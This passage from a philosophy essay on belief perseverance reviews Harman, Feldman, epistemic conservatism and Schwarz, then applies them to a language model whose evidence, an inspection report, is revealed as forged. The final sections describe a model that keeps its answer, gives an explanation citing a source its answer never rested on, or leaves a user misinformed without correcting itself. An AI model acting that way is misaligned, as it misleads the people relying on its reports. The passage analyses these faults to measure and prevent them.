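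Feldman takes a middle position, arguing that people who have lost their original justification for a belief often have a new one. He could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him when he mentioned the governor. That was reason enough to keep believing it. By contrast, if he believed that next Sunday would be sunny for a family picnic, with no forecast and no record of being right about such things, his belief would be unjustified. Harman's rule would still allow it, because he would not specifically believe that his reasons were bad.

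This is a better guide to retractions than either of Harman's theories. If someone has a good memory for politics, that supports her beliefs about politics. Once she learns that a particular belief came from a fabricated story, however, her general record no longer supports it. She has to respond when she learns where a belief came from, but she doesn't need to have stored every source in advance.

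Harman's reasoning also has an odd form, which Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, finds throughout the book: one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. But difficulty may excuse a mistake without making it correct. How much the mistake matters also depends on its size. Someone whose confidence should be 0.5 but stays at 0.6 loses very little accuracy (her average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.26), so careful record-keeping may not be worth the trouble. If she stays at 0.8, the error rises to 0.34. And what is too hard for a person can be easy for a computer, as truth maintenance systems show, so Harman's argument is a much weaker defense of persistence in a program with saved notes than in a person.

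The two theories may be formally closer than they look, since *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994) proves them mathematically equivalent. But any workable method needs some information about what supports what. Two doctors might hold all the same opinions about a drug, one relying on a single trial and the other on long experience with patients. If the trial turns out to be a fraud, only the first should change her mind, and nobody could tell this from a list of their opinions. For this reason, Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory of revision must take account of the arguments behind beliefs, not just the beliefs and the logical relations between them.

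### Does believing something count in its favour?

Harman's theory also gives some weight to stability. *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View* (Harman, Bienkowski and Salem, 1987) sets out two basic principles, which are to change as little as possible and to make one's beliefs explain one another. Some philosophers go further and defend epistemic conservatism, the view that believing a claim is itself a reason, if only a slight one, to go on believing it. Ted Poston defends a version of it in a 2014 book, and Syndicate's symposium on the book, *Reason and Explanation*, quotes him as holding that belief gives a proposition "some positive merit".

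Epistemic conservatism is the only position here that rejects the never-exposed baseline outright. If two people have the same evidence, but one of them came to believe a claim because of a report that turned out to be false, the baseline implies that they should now be equally confident in the claim. Conservatism holds that the believer may be entitled to slightly more confidence because she already holds the belief. The view's main attraction is that it explains why people can reasonably keep beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten.

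Critics of conservatism imagine a detective who has narrowed a crime down to two suspects. She finds strong evidence against one and concludes that he did it, then finds equally strong evidence against the other. She should now suspend judgment, but conservatism seems to let her keep blaming whichever man she happened to investigate first. Defenders answer that conservatism does not justify keeping a belief when there are equally good reasons to deny it.

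That answer works for the detective but creates a problem when evidence is discredited. If only contrary reasons can defeat a belief, undercutting evidence never can, and the student with the invented score is entitled to keep believing that she is gifted. A defender could say that a belief must be given up when there are no reasons on either side, because the two sides are then equally good. But then conservatism would no longer protect beliefs whose grounds have been forgotten, which was its main purpose.

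It also implies that anyone who got you to believe a lie for five minutes would have given you a reason to keep believing it, even after they confessed. In the firefighter experiment, the researchers would have given the two groups reasons to hold opposite beliefs, even though they assigned people to the groups at random. This may be tolerable if the reason is very slight, but a very slight reason can't justify as much persistence as researchers usually find.

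In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz gives a stronger argument for keeping a belief that current evidence no longer supports. It applies when a person's evidence deteriorates, leaving her knowing less about her situation than before. Someone who checked a clock an hour ago and can no longer see it should not forget what she learned about the time. Dropping beliefs whenever this happened would predictably make her less accurate. It would also expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept individually as fair but that together are sure to lose money. The argument does not extend to fabricated evidence, because an invented report, unlike a look at a working clock, never carried any information about the world. Letting it keep influencing her beliefs makes her less accurate.

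### Four cases for a language model

Suppose an engineer gives a language model an inspection report and asks whether a footbridge's cables are corroded. The model answers that they probably are and cites the report as its reason. The engineer then says the report was forged, and the model repeats its answer. A reader may not be able to tell from the conversation alone whether the answer is at fault, the explanation is, or neither is.

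| Situation | What should happen to the answer | Where the fault lies if the model repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The report was the only basis for the answer | It should return to what the model would answer without the report | In the answer |
| Photographs in the conversation also show rust | It can stay "probably", with less confidence | Nowhere, if the model now relies on the photographs |
| The model would have answered "probably" without any report | It should stay the same | In the explanation, from the start |
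| The claim of forgery is itself doubtful | It should move part of the way back | Nowhere, if the model has weighed the doubt correctly |

When the report was the only basis for the answer, repeating the answer is belief perseverance in the strict sense, and none of the philosophical defences justifies it. Forgetting the original grounds can't excuse it, because the report and the retraction are both in the conversation. The model may produce a new reason, for example that the bridge is near the sea. This could be a real discovery, or a story that any model could have produced for either answer. To find out, the engineer could start a new conversation that mentions the sea but not the report. If the model no longer answers that the cables are probably corroded, the new reason was not enough to support that answer.

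Photographs of rust would justify some belief in corrosion even after the report is discredited. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.5, the photographs multiply the odds of corrosion by three, and the report had multiplied them by four. Discrediting the report should then lower the model's probability from 0.92 to 0.75. "Probably" fairly describes both figures, so a researcher who recorded only the wording would see no change and might suspect perseverance. But if the probability has fallen as it should, the persistence effect is zero. If the model still reports 0.92, its answer is wrong even though the wording is acceptable. If the probability is right but the model still cites the forged report, its explanation is wrong.

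The answer may also have come from what the model learned in training, as tests of written reasoning suggest often happens on questions that are easy for a model. In that case, the answer should stay the same, but the explanation was misleading even before anyone mentioned a forgery. This does practical harm, because the engineer may have thought that checking the report would also check the answer. What the model learned might also support the answer poorly, which would be a different fault from perseverance.

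In the last case, the engineer's message is evidence of forgery but not proof. If the model thinks there is a 30% chance that the report was genuine, a belief that rose from 0.5 to 0.8 should end at 0.59. A model that stays at 0.8 has ignored the message, and one that drops to 0.5 has treated it as certain, so both give the wrong answer. If the model moves to about 0.59 and says it is not certain the report was forged, both its answer and its explanation are sound.

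Doubt about the correction could easily be used to excuse any persistent belief, so researchers need to measure it separately. They can ask the model how likely it is that the report was genuine and put the answer into the formula. If the model answers 10% but its belief stays at 0.7, it has kept two-thirds of the rise when its own estimate justifies only a tenth, and distrust can't explain the difference. The same check would work on people, and it resembles the method of Sanna and colleagues, who built a network from each participant's own assumptions.

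A model can respond correctly to the forgery and still leave the engineer misinformed, for instance if she has already acted on its earlier answer and the model never mentions that the answer has changed. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, analyse a legal assistant that tells a client she has 30 days to appeal when the real limit is 15. The assistant believed what it told her, so it did not lie. They prove that a duty to assert only what one believes at the time would never require the assistant to correct itself. They therefore add a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids a speaker to let a listener go on believing something the speaker no longer believes. A theory that judges acts by their consequences also requires the correction, but only while it can still help the client meet the deadline.

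In their formal system, retracting a statement means telling the listener that it is false. This definition fits the appeal deadline case, because the assistant has learned the correct deadline. It would be too strong for the footbridge case. If the forged report was the model's only evidence, the model should tell the engineer that it no longer has grounds for its answer and that the cables may still be corroded.
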